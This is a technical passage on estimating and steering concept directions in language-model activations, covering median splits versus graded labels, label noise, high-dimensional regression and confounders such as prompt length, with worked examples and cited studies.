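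The calculation so far applies to the covariance direction. In the blog post *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*, Gelman (2015) published a correction by the psychologist Gary McClelland, who argued that the percentages hold exactly only when the two variables are uncorrelated and fall as the correlation rises, though the change is trivial below a correlation of about 0.5. This problem does not affect the direction of a mean difference, because the extra error comes from variation in the scores within each group, which moves the activations only along v and so changes only the vector's length.

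The regression direction does not escape it. Let R² be the share of the graded score's variance that the activations explain. With jointly normal data and many more examples than dimensions, a median split keeps

(2/π)(1 − R²) / (1 − 2R²/π)

of the information about the regression direction. This is 64% when R² is near zero, 47% when R² is 0.5 and 15% when it is 0.9. A label that the activations predict almost perfectly, such as a log-probability margin, is therefore the worst kind to split before a regression.

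### When splitting costs nothing or helps

The same formula shows when raw scores lose their advantage. The table gives the effective number of examples, as a fraction of n, for three weighting methods. When examples are weighted by rank, tied scores each get the average of their ranks.

| Case | Raw scores | Two groups | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, normally distributed score | 100% | 64% | 95% |
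| 2% of the scores are wrong by ten standard deviations | 33% | 61% | 88% |
| 68% of the scores are at the ceiling | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| The concept has only two levels | 64% | 100% | 75% |

In the second case, a few very large errors dominate the covariance. If the examples are split into two groups instead, each of these errors counts no more than any other mistake. Errors this large can't occur in scores between 0 and 1, but they can occur in margins and population counts.

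The third case uses the share of questions on which Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 in Dai and Wang's tests. It assumes that the underlying confidence is normally distributed and that the scale records anything above 100 as 100. Under these assumptions, comparing the answers at 100 with all the others works slightly better than using the raw numbers, which give too much weight to the few low ratings.

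In the last case, the activations are a step function of the score. The model might represent a request as either harmful or harmless, while the judge also grades the harmful requests by severity. If the judge's scores are normally distributed and the step is at the median, a median split matches the concept exactly, and the raw scores add variation unrelated to the activations. Cohen names step functions as an exception to the argument against splitting, but recommends modeling the curve directly. Plotting the projected activations against the score would show whether there is a step.

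Ranks are never the worst choice in the table and lose only 5% when the scores are accurate, so they are a reasonable default.

### Label noise and reliability

Suppose the score is y = c + ε, where the error ε is independent of the activation. Such noise leaves the expected covariance direction alone, but it makes the estimate less precise. The squared correlation between y and c is

Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(ε))

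which psychologists call the reliability of the score. The effective number of examples is n times the reliability, so 1,000 prompts scored with a reliability of 0.5 are worth 500 scored perfectly.

Splitting noisy scores adds error to the measurement error they already have. Cohen therefore calls the common argument for splitting, that noisy scores don't need a fine scale, a misconception. If the noise is normally distributed, the two losses compound, so a median split of the 1,000 noisy scores leaves as much information as 318 noise-free scores.

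Labels from repeated sampling show how to spend a limited budget. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the researcher estimates each one from K sampled answers. The true rates have a variance of 1/12 and the average sampling variance is 1/(6K), so the reliability is K/(K + 2). This is 71% for K = 5 and 96% for K = 50, the two values that Lugoloobi and colleagues used. With a fixed budget of 5,000 answers, the options compare as follows:

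| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Reliability | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 96% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 71% | 714 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 33% | 1,667 |

Sampling one answer per prompt gives the best estimate of the covariance direction, even though each label is then only right or wrong, because new prompts average out both the label noise and the unrelated variation in the activations, while extra answers to the same prompt reduce only the label noise. This assumes that suitable prompts with known answers are easy to find. Checking predicted success rates on individual prompts still requires many answers per test prompt (a large K).

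Label noise affects regression more when the activations predict the true label well. The formula for a median split still applies, with the reliability in place of 2/π and R² measured for the noise-free label. If R² is 0.9, a reliability of 0.5 leaves 9% of the information about the regression direction.

All of this requires errors that are unrelated to the activation, unlike the bias of a judge who scores long answers higher.

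### Four hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions

The error of a mean depends on the total variance T, not directly on the number of dimensions d. The effective rank, which is T divided by the largest variance in any direction, is a useful summary. It equals d if activations vary equally in all directions and is much smaller if a few directions account for most of the variance.

Take d = 4,096 and n = 400, with 200 examples in each group. Let the group means be 2 units apart and the largest within-group variance be 1. The expected squared error of the mean difference is T(1/200 + 1/200):

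| Within-group variance | Effective rank | Expected squared error | Typical cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in all 4,096 directions | 4,096 | 41 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 50 directions, 0.001 in the others | 54 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

The two cases have the same dimension, number of examples and gap between the groups, but only the second gives a usable vector.

Least squares needs more examples. After centering, 400 activations span at most 399 dimensions, so they provide no information about the weights in the other 3,697. Even with more examples than dimensions (n > d), the estimated weights can still be inaccurate. For normally distributed activations with a variance of 1 in every direction, the expected squared error of the weights is about d/(n − d) times the variance of the label noise. That factor is 4.5 with 5,000 examples and 0.7 with 10,000.

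Ridge regression always produces an estimate, but its weight vector lies within the span of the centered activations. If activations vary equally in all directions, this span contains on average 9.7% of the true direction's squared length, so the cosine between the ridge estimate and the true direction is typically at most about 0.31, whatever the penalty.

With 50 dominant directions, ridge regression can be much more accurate than unpenalized regression because it accepts some bias to reduce variance. Suppose the label noise has variance 1 and the researcher estimates the weight along each principal component separately from 400 examples. Without a penalty, the sampling variance of each weight is 1/(400s), where s is the variance along that component. This is 0.0025 when s = 1 and 2.5 when s = 0.001.

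A penalty of λ = 1 multiplies each weight by s/(s + 1). It halves the weights along the 50 large components, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. It reduces the weights along the small components to about a thousandth, which lowers their sampling variance from 2.5 to 0.0000025. But the estimate also loses almost all of any true weight along the small components. This does little harm to readings but could matter for steering.

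Graded labels don't solve this problem. 400 examples with graded labels carry as much information as 628 with median-split labels, and both numbers are far below 4,096. For regression in this setting, the spread of variance across directions and the choice of penalty matter more than whether the labels are graded.

### Rates for sliced inverse regression

Sliced inverse regression also needs many examples per dimension. *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2015) proves that, under mild conditions, the estimate approaches the true subspace if and only if d/n approaches zero. In the example, d/n is about 10.

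The number of slices adds another trade-off. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Slicing-free Inverse Regression in High-dimensional Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, explain that too few slices can miss part of the relation between score and activation, while too many leave too few examples in each slice for a stable average. Their alternative has no slices. It compares every pair of examples and weights the pair by the difference between the two scores:

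−E[(h − μ)(h′ − μ)ᵀ |y − y′|]

Here (h, y) and (h′, y′) are two independent examples. The eigenvectors of this matrix with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space as the average activations at each score, so the method uses the full graded score. It also accepts several scores at once, such as separate ratings of refusal, specificity and convincingness.

Much faster rates are possible if the relevant directions involve only a few coordinates. *On the optimality of sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2017) gives the best achievable squared error between the true and estimated projection matrices. For k directions that use only s of the d coordinates, with k fixed, it is of order

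(ks + s log(ed/s)) / (nλ)

where e is the base of natural logarithms and λ measures how strongly the average activation varies with the score along the weakest relevant direction. The dimension d now appears only inside a logarithm. For one direction with 50 active coordinates and n = 400, the expression is still 0.8/λ before constants, while two completely different directions have a squared distance of 2. So 400 examples would be barely adequate even in this favorable case.

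*A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for d > n that never inverts the estimated covariance matrix. Each entry of the matrices it uses has an error of order √(log d / n), or about 0.14 in the example. Each matrix has 16.8 million entries, so these errors add up unless only a few coordinates matter. The analysis assumes the linearity condition, light-tailed activations, and an average activation that changes smoothly with the score.

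Sparsity is a doubtful assumption for raw activations, because there is no obvious reason to expect a network to represent harmfulness with only 50 of its 4,096 coordinates. A researcher could look for a basis in which the direction is sparse, but finding that basis also takes data.

### Links with no linear component

When the link function is symmetric in the index u = β·h, as in the toy model of entropy, Cov(h, y) is zero. A method then has to estimate β from squares or higher powers of the activations.

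If the link has no linear component, the signal is much weaker at the start of the search. In 4,096 dimensions, a random first guess has a cosine with β of only about 1/64. The signal a gradient method gets from a component of degree k in the link is proportional to the (k − 1)th power of that cosine. The signal from a linear component therefore doesn't depend on the guess, but it shrinks by a factor of 64 for a quadratic component and by a factor of 262,144 for one of degree 4.

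Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, study how many examples are needed when activations follow a standard normal distribution. The number depends on the generative exponent, s*, which is 1 if the average of u changes with the score, 2 if only the average of u² does, and higher if the first change appears in a polynomial of higher degree. A broad class of efficient algorithms needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d or d^(s*/2), whichever is larger. Chen and colleagues give a training method for a two-layer network that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

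Polynomial links have an exponent of 1 or 2, so they need on the order of d examples. The entropy of a choice between two answers also has an exponent of 2, because low entropy means a large u². The earlier figure of 12.8 million examples for such a link therefore applies to a single round of kernel regression, not to all methods.

Other links require many more examples. For the score u² exp(−u²), two different values of u² give the same score, and the average of u² is 1 at every score. The exponent is 4, so estimating the direction requires on the order of d² examples, or 16.8 million for d = 4,096. In simulations with this link, the necessary sample size grew roughly as d².

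Without reducing the dimension, 400 examples are too few even for an exponent of 2. In the toy model of entropy, the low-entropy prompts had a variance of 1.8 along β after whitening and 1 in every unrelated direction. With 200 such prompts in 4,096 dimensions, sampling noise produces directions with an apparent variance of about 30, which hides β. Reducing the activations to 50 dimensions lowers this noise level to about 2.25, and β then appears with a variance of about 2.4, just above the noise.

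### How quickly measured vectors settle

Experiments agree with the basic rate for averages. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied vectors that separate a fixed set of concept examples from N randomly drawn reference examples. They proved that the vector's variance, summed over its coordinates, falls as 1/N for logistic regression, support vector machines and the difference of means. For the difference of means, this variance equals the total variance of the reference activations divided by N.

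They then varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each value of N, using models for images, tables, text, and images with text. The variance of the vectors fell roughly as 1/N for all of these models. On the tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable method for any given amount of computation.

These figures leave out the sampling error from the concept examples, which stay the same in every run. If there are only 50 of them, as is typical in one popular image dataset, this error remains however large N becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many reference examples as possible for steering, but having too few concept examples can still limit accuracy.

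A stable vector can still give unstable results. Wenkmann and Garreau also measured a popular score, the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector raises the class's output. The variance of this score often stopped falling as N grew, probably because the step has almost no effect for some images, so tiny changes in the vector flip the effect's sign. Averaging the score over several independent vectors reduced the variance.

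*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured the convergence of steering vectors on 36 datasets of behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, it computed a reference vector from 500 contrast pairs and compared it with vectors from 25 random subsets of those pairs at each subset size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

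The reference includes the pairs in the subset, and it has less noise than a second small sample would. If the noise is independent between pairs, a cosine of 0.9 in this test corresponds to about 0.87 with the true mean difference, and to only 0.76 between two separate samples of 100 pairs. The 0.76 is the figure to compare with the split-half similarities that Scherbakov and colleagues and Henry reported.

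Convergence was faster for behaviors that were easier to steer, because their individual difference vectors pointed in more similar directions. Prompt format affected convergence even more. When prompts included an instruction to show the behavior or its opposite and ended before the answer, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets.

A vector can converge quickly and still be wrong. Across seven prompt formats, vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. An instruction adds the same text to every pair, so its effect on the activations is very consistent, and averaging quickly isolates that effect whether or not it corresponds to the behavior.

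### Hard and soft labels for 512 concepts

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) made the largest direct comparison of binary and graded labels for steering. They tested 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, places a person might love, academic experts and personas. For each concept they used 400 prompts about general statements such as "Truth is objective". Half began with a prefix that evoked the concept, for example by asking the model to play someone afraid of marriage.

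The hard label was 1 for prompts with the prefix and 0 for the rest. The soft label replaced the 1 with the share of a chosen token's attention weights that fell on the prefix. Davarmanesh and colleagues reasoned that the same prefix affects some prompts more than others. For example, a fear of snakes changes the answer to a question about one's greatest fear, but not to one about the color of the sky.

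They also changed which token the activations came from. Earlier work used the same token near the end of the prompt at every layer. The new method used whichever of the last four tokens had the highest attention to the prefix at each layer. The table separates the effects of the two changes for Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is an average success rate over five questions per concept. GPT-4o judged the answers, and only the best steering strength counted for each question.

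| Method | Fixed token, hard labels | Chosen token, hard labels | Chosen token, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machine | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |
| Difference of means | 42.1% | 74.4% | Not tested |

For Recursive Feature Machines, choosing the token added 28.9 points and soft labels added another 16.6. For linear regression, choosing the token added 10.6 points and soft labels added 32.7. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried more steering strengths with soft labels, which could have raised those scores. But when they tried the same range with hard labels, the average for Recursive Feature Machines stayed at about 78%.

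The result did not hold for every model. With 400 prompts, soft labels lowered the success rate of Recursive Feature Machines on Llama-3.1-70B from 83.0% to 72.5%, but raised it on Llama-3.3-70B from 74.7% to 83.0%. With 1,200 prompts, they raised it on both models, by 0.9 percentage points on Llama-3.1-70B and 13.8 on Llama-3.3-70B.

The gains from soft labels probably come more from a change in the target than from lower sampling noise. With hard labels, the target is the direction that best detects the prefix, while soft labels give more weight to examples in which the prefix had a strong effect. If noise were the main problem with hard labels, tripling the number of prompts should have helped. Instead, it raised their success rate by only 0.4 points on Llama-3.1-70B and lowered it by 2.6 on Llama-3.3-70B.

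The experiment used attention to the prefix as a stand-in for the strength of the concept, and nobody scored how fearful or expert the model's answers to the training prompts were. It therefore shows that a well-chosen graded label can greatly improve steering, but not that behavioral labels such as entropy, stated confidence or a judge's harmfulness score would do the same.

Davarmanesh and colleagues write that the difference of means doesn't readily accept soft labels, but the covariance direction does. With hard labels, the difference of means beat linear regression by 23.6 points at the chosen token. The table doesn't include the covariance direction with soft labels, so it is unclear how much of regression's improvement comes from regression itself rather than the soft labels.

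## Confounders: when the label also tracks length, topic or style

More examples and finer labels reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove the effect of a confounder, such as prompt length when the harmful prompts are also longer. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and task framing as common unintended differences between the two sides of a contrast.

Length is an especially hard confounder to avoid because both activations and labels track it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that language models linearly encode how much output remains, and one of its probes predicts a response's length from the last token of the prompt. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty scores from Llama-3.1-8B also depend on length. Average token entropy fell as outputs grew longer, even though averaging over tokens is supposed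 to remove the effect of length.

### How far a confounder turns the estimate

Suppose h = ca + zb + noise, where c is the level of the concept, z is the confounder, and a and b are the vectors along which they move the activations. The noise is independent of both. If the score y equals c, then

Cov(h, y)/Var(y) = a + βb, with β = Cov(z, c)/Var(c)

Here β is the slope of the confounder z on the concept c. If c and z each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, then β is 0.6. If a and b are also orthogonal unit vectors, the covariance direction is a + 0.6b. Its cosine with a is 1/√1.36, or about 0.86, so it is about 31 degrees from a.

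A median split gives the same direction if the confounder's average value changes linearly with the concept, because the split then multiplies both terms by the same number. More data only makes the estimate of a + 0.6b more precise.

The error also depends on how strongly the confounder affects the activations. If b is three times as long as a, the cosine falls to 0.49 with the same correlation of 0.6. A judge who favors long texts also increases the error. If a and b are unit vectors again and the score is c + 0.3z, the cosine is 0.80.

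*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confounder as a variable that affects the data and whose association with the label differs between the sample and the population where the model will be used. By this definition, length isn't a confounder for a detector used only on prompts where length and harm are related as they are in the sample. Length is still a problem for steering, because adding a + 0.6b pushes every activation toward greater length, whatever the population.

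### A clean filter with a confounded pattern

Regression can measure the concept without picking up the confounder. Without noise, least squares in the example returns the filter a, and a·h equals c exactly. But multiplying this filter by Σ to get its pattern gives a + 0.6b, which includes the confounder's direction. A researcher who reads with the filter and edits along the pattern would therefore measure harm correctly but change both harm and length.

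Noise and regularization weaken the filter's protection. If the noise has variance s in every direction and the ridge penalty is λ, the regression direction is proportional to

(0.64 + s + λ)a + 0.6(s + λ)b

When s + λ is zero, the confounder does not affect the estimated direction. When s + λ is 1, the direction's cosine with a is 0.94, and as s + λ grows further, the direction approaches a + 0.6b. The regression gives length some weight because, in this sample, length helps predict the concept when the concept's own signal is noisy. A heavier penalty has the same effect as more noise because the direction depends only on the sum s + λ.

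The main remedies for confounding work in different ways:

| Remedy | How it works | With graded labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residualizing | Subtracts the part of the label or activations that the confounder predicts | Works unchanged | Removes real signal if the concept causes the confounder |
| Matched pairs | Compares examples with the same confounder value | Exact pairs are hard to build | Discards data at the ends of the scale |
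| Projecting out | Removes the confounder's direction from the vector | Works unchanged if that direction is known | Removes part of the concept if the directions overlap |
| Several environments | Seeks a direction that predicts the label in every environment | Needs a different loss, and bins for a continuous confounder | Needs examples that break the correlation |

### Residualizing the label or the activations

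To residualize a variable, the researcher predicts it from the confounder and keeps the prediction error. In the example, the best prediction of the score is 0.6z, which leaves y − 0.6z. This residual has a covariance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 with the concept and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the confounder, so

Cov(h, y − 0.6z) = 0.64a

The method recovers a exactly, but with some loss of precision. The 1,000 prompts now count as 640 by the formula for the effective number of examples. They would count as only 190 if the correlation were 0.9.

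Subtracting the predictable part from every activation coordinate, instead of from the label, also gives 0.64a. Adjusting the label is therefore simplest for averaging, since each example has only one label value.

For regression, it matters whether the researcher adjusts the activations or only the label. If the researcher adjusts only the label, least squares without noise fits c − 0.6z to the original activations and returns a − 0.6b. This error is as large as that of the confounded estimate, but in the opposite direction. Regressing on adjusted activations returns a.

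Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, controlled for prompt length. A probe on the last prompt token's activations predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. The probe scored 0.881 on raw activations and 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from each of the 2,560 coordinates. Most of the signal is therefore not a linear effect of length, though it may still reflect the topic or type of task.

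Some studies instead adjust the probe's scores, which leaves the direction unchanged. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes the effects of response length and average log-probability from the scores. This tests whether the scores contain any information beyond those two variables.

Linear adjustment misses curved effects, such as a length effect that levels off. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) describes Robinson's method, which uses flexible models to predict both variables from the confounder, then relates the two sets of residuals. For the covariance direction, the remaining bias is the average product of the two models' prediction errors, so it disappears if the model for either the score or the activations is exactly right.

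Subtracting a confounder's linear effect may make confounding worse for nonlinear predictors such as Recursive Feature Machines. *Confound-leakage* simulates a feature related to the label only through a binary confounder. Subtracting the confounder's linear effect should have left nothing to predict, but it raised a small decision tree's R² from 0.29 to 0.42. The subtraction had moved one group's values into the gaps between the other group's values, so the tree could tell the groups apart more easily.

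Residualizing also depends on measuring the confounder well. A tokenizer counts length exactly, but labels for style or topic contain errors. If half the variance in the measured confounder is error, adjusting the score in the example only raises the cosine with a from 0.86 to 0.94.

### When the supposed confounder is part of the concept

The numbers in the example also fit a different causal account. Suppose the concept is the difficulty of a question, and harder questions make the model write longer answers. One more unit of difficulty then changes the activation by *a* directly and by 0.6*b* through length, for a total of *a* + 0.6*b*. In that case the original covariance direction was right, and residualizing removes part of the concept's effect. If difficulty affected the activations only through length, residualizing would remove the whole effect.

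The correlations are the same under both accounts, so the researcher has to choose between them based on how the text and labels were produced. The choice also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change how difficult the model considers a question without making the answer longer would still want *a*.

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, warns that removing a confounder can also remove variance of interest. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, argue that whether adjusting for a covariate helps or harms depends on the dataset, and that researchers should measure the bias before choosing what to adjust for. They say that researchers usually regress out every available covariate instead, believing that extra ones can't do harm.

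Vashurin and colleagues offer a compromise for graded uncertainty scores. In translation, quality hardly changed with length, so they subtracted the whole length trend. In grade-school math, longer answers were less often correct, and in summarization, longer summaries were slightly better. For these tasks they used

u − û(L) − q̂(L)

where u is the uncertainty score, L is the output's length, and û and q̂ are the uncertainty and quality that straight-line fits predict from length. The last term restores the part of the trend that reflects real differences in quality. It requires quality scores for some of the outputs, and the two scores must be on comparable scales. A researcher could apply the same correction to entropy labels before estimating a direction.

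### Matching and weighting examples

Contrast pairs matched on length and topic avoid the problem and are easy to build for two classes, but Rao and colleagues note that matching becomes much harder when the target is continuous or there are many confounders. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting muscular strength from brain scans, where matching men and women on strength would discard much of the data at both ends of the scale. Similarly, if the most harmful responses are nearly all long, matching on length would discard them, even though extreme scores carry the most information about the direction.

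Graded labels don't require the two members of a pair to have opposite scores, however. The researcher can pair any two prompts i and j with similar lengths and the same topic, and average

(hᵢ − hⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)

In the example, the expected value for pairs with equal z is 1.28a, so the confounder is gone. Pairs with a larger gap in score automatically count for more. Alternatively, a language model can rewrite one request at several levels of severity while keeping its topic and length fixed, though it may add a style of its own at each level.

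Rao and colleagues also tested weighting, which makes the sample resemble one where the confounder and the label are unrelated. Each example's weight is the probability density of its confounder and label in the target population, divided by their density in the sample. The method works with continuous scores, but it becomes unstable when the correlation is strong. If both variables are normally distributed, the weights have infinite variance once the correlation reaches 0.5, so a few unusual examples can dominate the estimate.

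They compared these approaches by using brain scans to predict cognitive test scores, with sex as the confounder, and age, with scanning site as the confounder. On unbiased test samples, neither adjusting the scans nor weighting predicted more accurately than ignoring the confounder, and adding the confounder as a predictor was worse. These results concern prediction accuracy, so an adjusted direction could still be better for steering.

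### Projecting out shared variation

A researcher who knows the confounder direction b can subtract the estimate's component along b. This works for any kind of label because it changes only the final vector. If b is orthogonal to the concept direction a, the subtraction turns a + 0.6b into a. If a and b overlap, it also removes part of the concept. When their cosine is 0.5, for example, the result has a cosine of only 0.87 with a.

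Estimating b from the same data mixes in the concept, because the covariance of the activations with the confounder is b + 0.6a. Projecting this out leaves a vector along a − 0.6b, whose cosine with a is again 0.86. Estimating b from texts in which the concept doesn't vary avoids this problem.

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the questions alone to keep the subject and difficulty of math problems out of a steering vector for self-reflection. They ran each question through a small reasoning model without an answer, found the four main axes along which the activations varied, and removed them from the vector. This raised accuracy on math problems by 1.6 percentage points over the existing method. Unreliable labels were a bigger problem than question content, since discarding training examples where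 the model didn't reliably reproduce the reflection raised accuracy by 7.0 points. The two changes together raised it by 7.8 points.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, published in October 2026, doesn't need to know the confounder. It requires texts for several concepts and treats the other concepts as examples of irrelevant variation. Let μ be the average of the concepts' mean activations, and let S be the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ within one concept. The method then has three steps:

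1. Compute A = S_target − r × (the average S of the other concepts), where r sets how heavily to penalize shared variation.
2. Take the top k eigenvectors of A. These are directions along which the target's activations lie far from μ and the others don't.
3. Project the target's mean, minus μ, onto the space those eigenvectors span, and steer with the result.

To test the method, the researchers introduced topic as a confounder. They grouped the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics, then compared a dataset that had natural topic proportions to one of equal size that drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The skew reduced the unprojected vector's AxBench score from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 from removing the known topic direction. The cosine with the topic direction was 0.849 for the unprojected vector and 0.071 for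 the projected one.

In the main experiments, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench, adding the projection to an ordinary difference of means raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 points out of 2. A written prompt still did better, scoring 0.97 to 1.05 compared with 0.78 to 0.86. Using five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit.

The method can remove only variation that the other concepts share. If all the texts for the target concept were poems and none of the other texts were, the method could not separate poetic style from the target concept.

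The method doesn't extend easily to graded labels because it needs separate classes. Using slices of a single score as competing classes would penalize the concept itself, because neighboring slices share it. A researcher could instead project Cov(h, y) onto a subspace learned by comparing the scored prompts with texts about other concepts, but the study didn't test this.

### Training on several environments

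A confounder's relation to the label often changes between datasets, while the concept's relation stays the same. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., November 2026) uses this difference in a method called CARE. The researcher marks each example with its environment, such as its prompt style. CARE then fits one shared direction and, for each environment, a separate correction orthogonal to it. An optional penalty discourages shared directions that work much better in some environments than in others. For new text from an unknown environment, the researcher needs only the shared direction.

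The training data had a strong artificial correlation between the label and a confounder. For refusal, 95% of the harmful prompts were adversarial (disguised as role-play, for example) and 95% of the harmless ones were direct requests. For grammatical number, the confounder was sentence complexity. Each direction was then tested on data with the same correlation, with no correlation, and with the correlation reversed. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the settings.

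| Task and model | Method | Same correlation | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | Difference of means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| | CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| Grammatical number, GPT-2 | Difference of means | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 |
| | CARE, shared direction | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 |

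The ordinary methods appear to work very well until the correlation between the label and the confounder changes. When that correlation was reversed, the difference of means for grammatical number was wrong 94% of the time, because it had mostly captured sentence complexity. CARE didn't always solve the problem. For refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, reversal lowered the accuracy of its shared direction to 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another, though the other methods did worse.

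CARE's advantage was smaller for steering. It had the strongest effect in 19 of 30 comparisons. The difference of means was strongest in the other 11, including the grammatical-number test where it gave such poor readings. Based on the bias formula, this may be because the vector a + βb still contains all of a, so adding it can change the concept even when b dominates the vector's readings. The formula also predicts side effects along b, which this steering measure doesn't capture.

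The shared direction also generalized to WildGuard, a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts, where it reached 79.7% accuracy with Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best competing method.

The study uses only binary labels. For graded labels, a researcher could replace the classification loss with squared error and divide a continuous confounder like length into bins. A simpler method, which the main comparison leaves out, uses the same information by subtracting each environment's average activation before computing the difference of means or Cov(h, y). This is residualization for a confounder with a few categories, so it already works with graded labels.

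### Steering chemical properties

The closest test with truly continuous labels comes from chemistry. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compress each molecule, written as a string of tokens, into 256 numbers and to reconstruct the molecule from them. They then fitted linear regressions to predict chemical properties from those numbers. The string's length, its counts of branch and ring tokens, and the entropy of its tokens could all act as confounders.

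To check each property, they removed the part of it that these four features predict and refitted the regression. They then started from 50 molecules, moved along the regression direction for the original property, and measured the property in the decoded molecules.

| Property | R², original | R², residualized | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heavy atoms | 0.98 | 0.66 | Rises steadily |
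| Share of saturated carbon atoms | 0.90 | 0.83 | Rises steadily |
| Polar surface area | 0.81 | 0.69 | Rises steadily |
| Fat solubility (cLogP) | 0.80 | 0.69 | Rises steadily |
| Ease of synthesis | 0.64 | 0.60 | Unstable |

The study used the residualized properties only as a diagnostic, so it doesn't show whether removing confounders from the label improves steering. The diagnostic also predicted steering poorly. Ease of synthesis kept nearly all of its R² but steered unreliably, while the number of heavy atoms lost the most R² and steered well. In the heavy-atom case, the concept probably causes the supposed confounder, string length, because a molecule with more atoms takes more tokens to write. The two have a rank correlation of 0.98.

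Even after residualization, the property directions aligned more closely with the confounder directions than random directions did. Based on the algebra above, one reason may be that Elabid and colleagues adjusted the labels but not the activations, so the regression had to subtract the confounders to predict what remained of the labels.

They also compared ridge with ordinary regression. Over 14 properties, ridge raised the average R² from 0.707 to 0.741 for the original labels and from 0.564 to 0.625 for the residualized ones. They still used ordinary regression for steering, reasoning that a penalty can rotate the direction. They compared the two methods only on prediction, so this choice is untested. The gains from ridge are surprisingly large. With 635,522 training molecules and 256 dimensions, ordinary regression has almost no sampling error for a penalty to reduce, so the gains probably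 come from some other difference between the two sets of fits.

### Controls for a claimed direction

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels, refit with the same settings and test on unshuffled data. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does this for a ridge probe on continuous targets, keeping the same number of principal components and the same penalty. In the molecular study, R² fell to about zero. The equivalent control for steering is to add a vector learned from shuffled labels. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviors in four models and found that directions learned from the real labels clearly outperformed directions learned from shuffled labels, random directions of the same length, and directions with matched side effects on unrelated text.

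Shuffling the labels can detect overfitting but not confounding, because it breaks their link to length as well as to the concept. A direction that represented only length would still pass the test. A stricter version shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, which preserves their link to length. In the example, directions fitted to these shuffled labels average 0.36a + 0.6b, which is the part of the estimate that length alone can produce. Subtracting it from a + 0.6b leaves 0.64a, the same result as residualizing.

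Spisak's partial confounder test checks whether a probe's readings depend on the confounder among examples with the same label. A plain correlation between the readings and the confounder can't show this, because in the example even a perfect reading of c has a correlation of 0.6 with length. The test draws many reshuffled copies of the confounder that keep its relation to the label, then checks whether the real confounder predicts the readings better than the copies do. It works with continuous labels and confounders and doesn't require refitting the probe.

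Noisy labels can cause a good direction to fail this test. If the score has a reliability of 0.5, a perfect reading of the concept still has a correlation of 0.47 with length after adjusting for the score.

Researchers can test whether a method excludes confounders by planting one whose direction they can measure. For a graded label, they could add a fixed sentence to prompts with a probability that rises with the score. The confounder's direction, b, is the average change in activations when the sentence is added to otherwise identical prompts. The cosine between b and the estimated concept direction shows how much of the confounder remains in the estimate. A low cosine is good evidence only that the method excludes similar confounders.

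The most direct control is to test on data where the correlation between the label and the confounder is absent or reversed. The table shows how well the reading correlates with the true concept in the running example, without noise.

| Direction | Correlation 0.6, as in training | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covariance direction, a and b equally long | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
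| Covariance direction, b three times as long | 0.70 | 0.18 | −0.46 |

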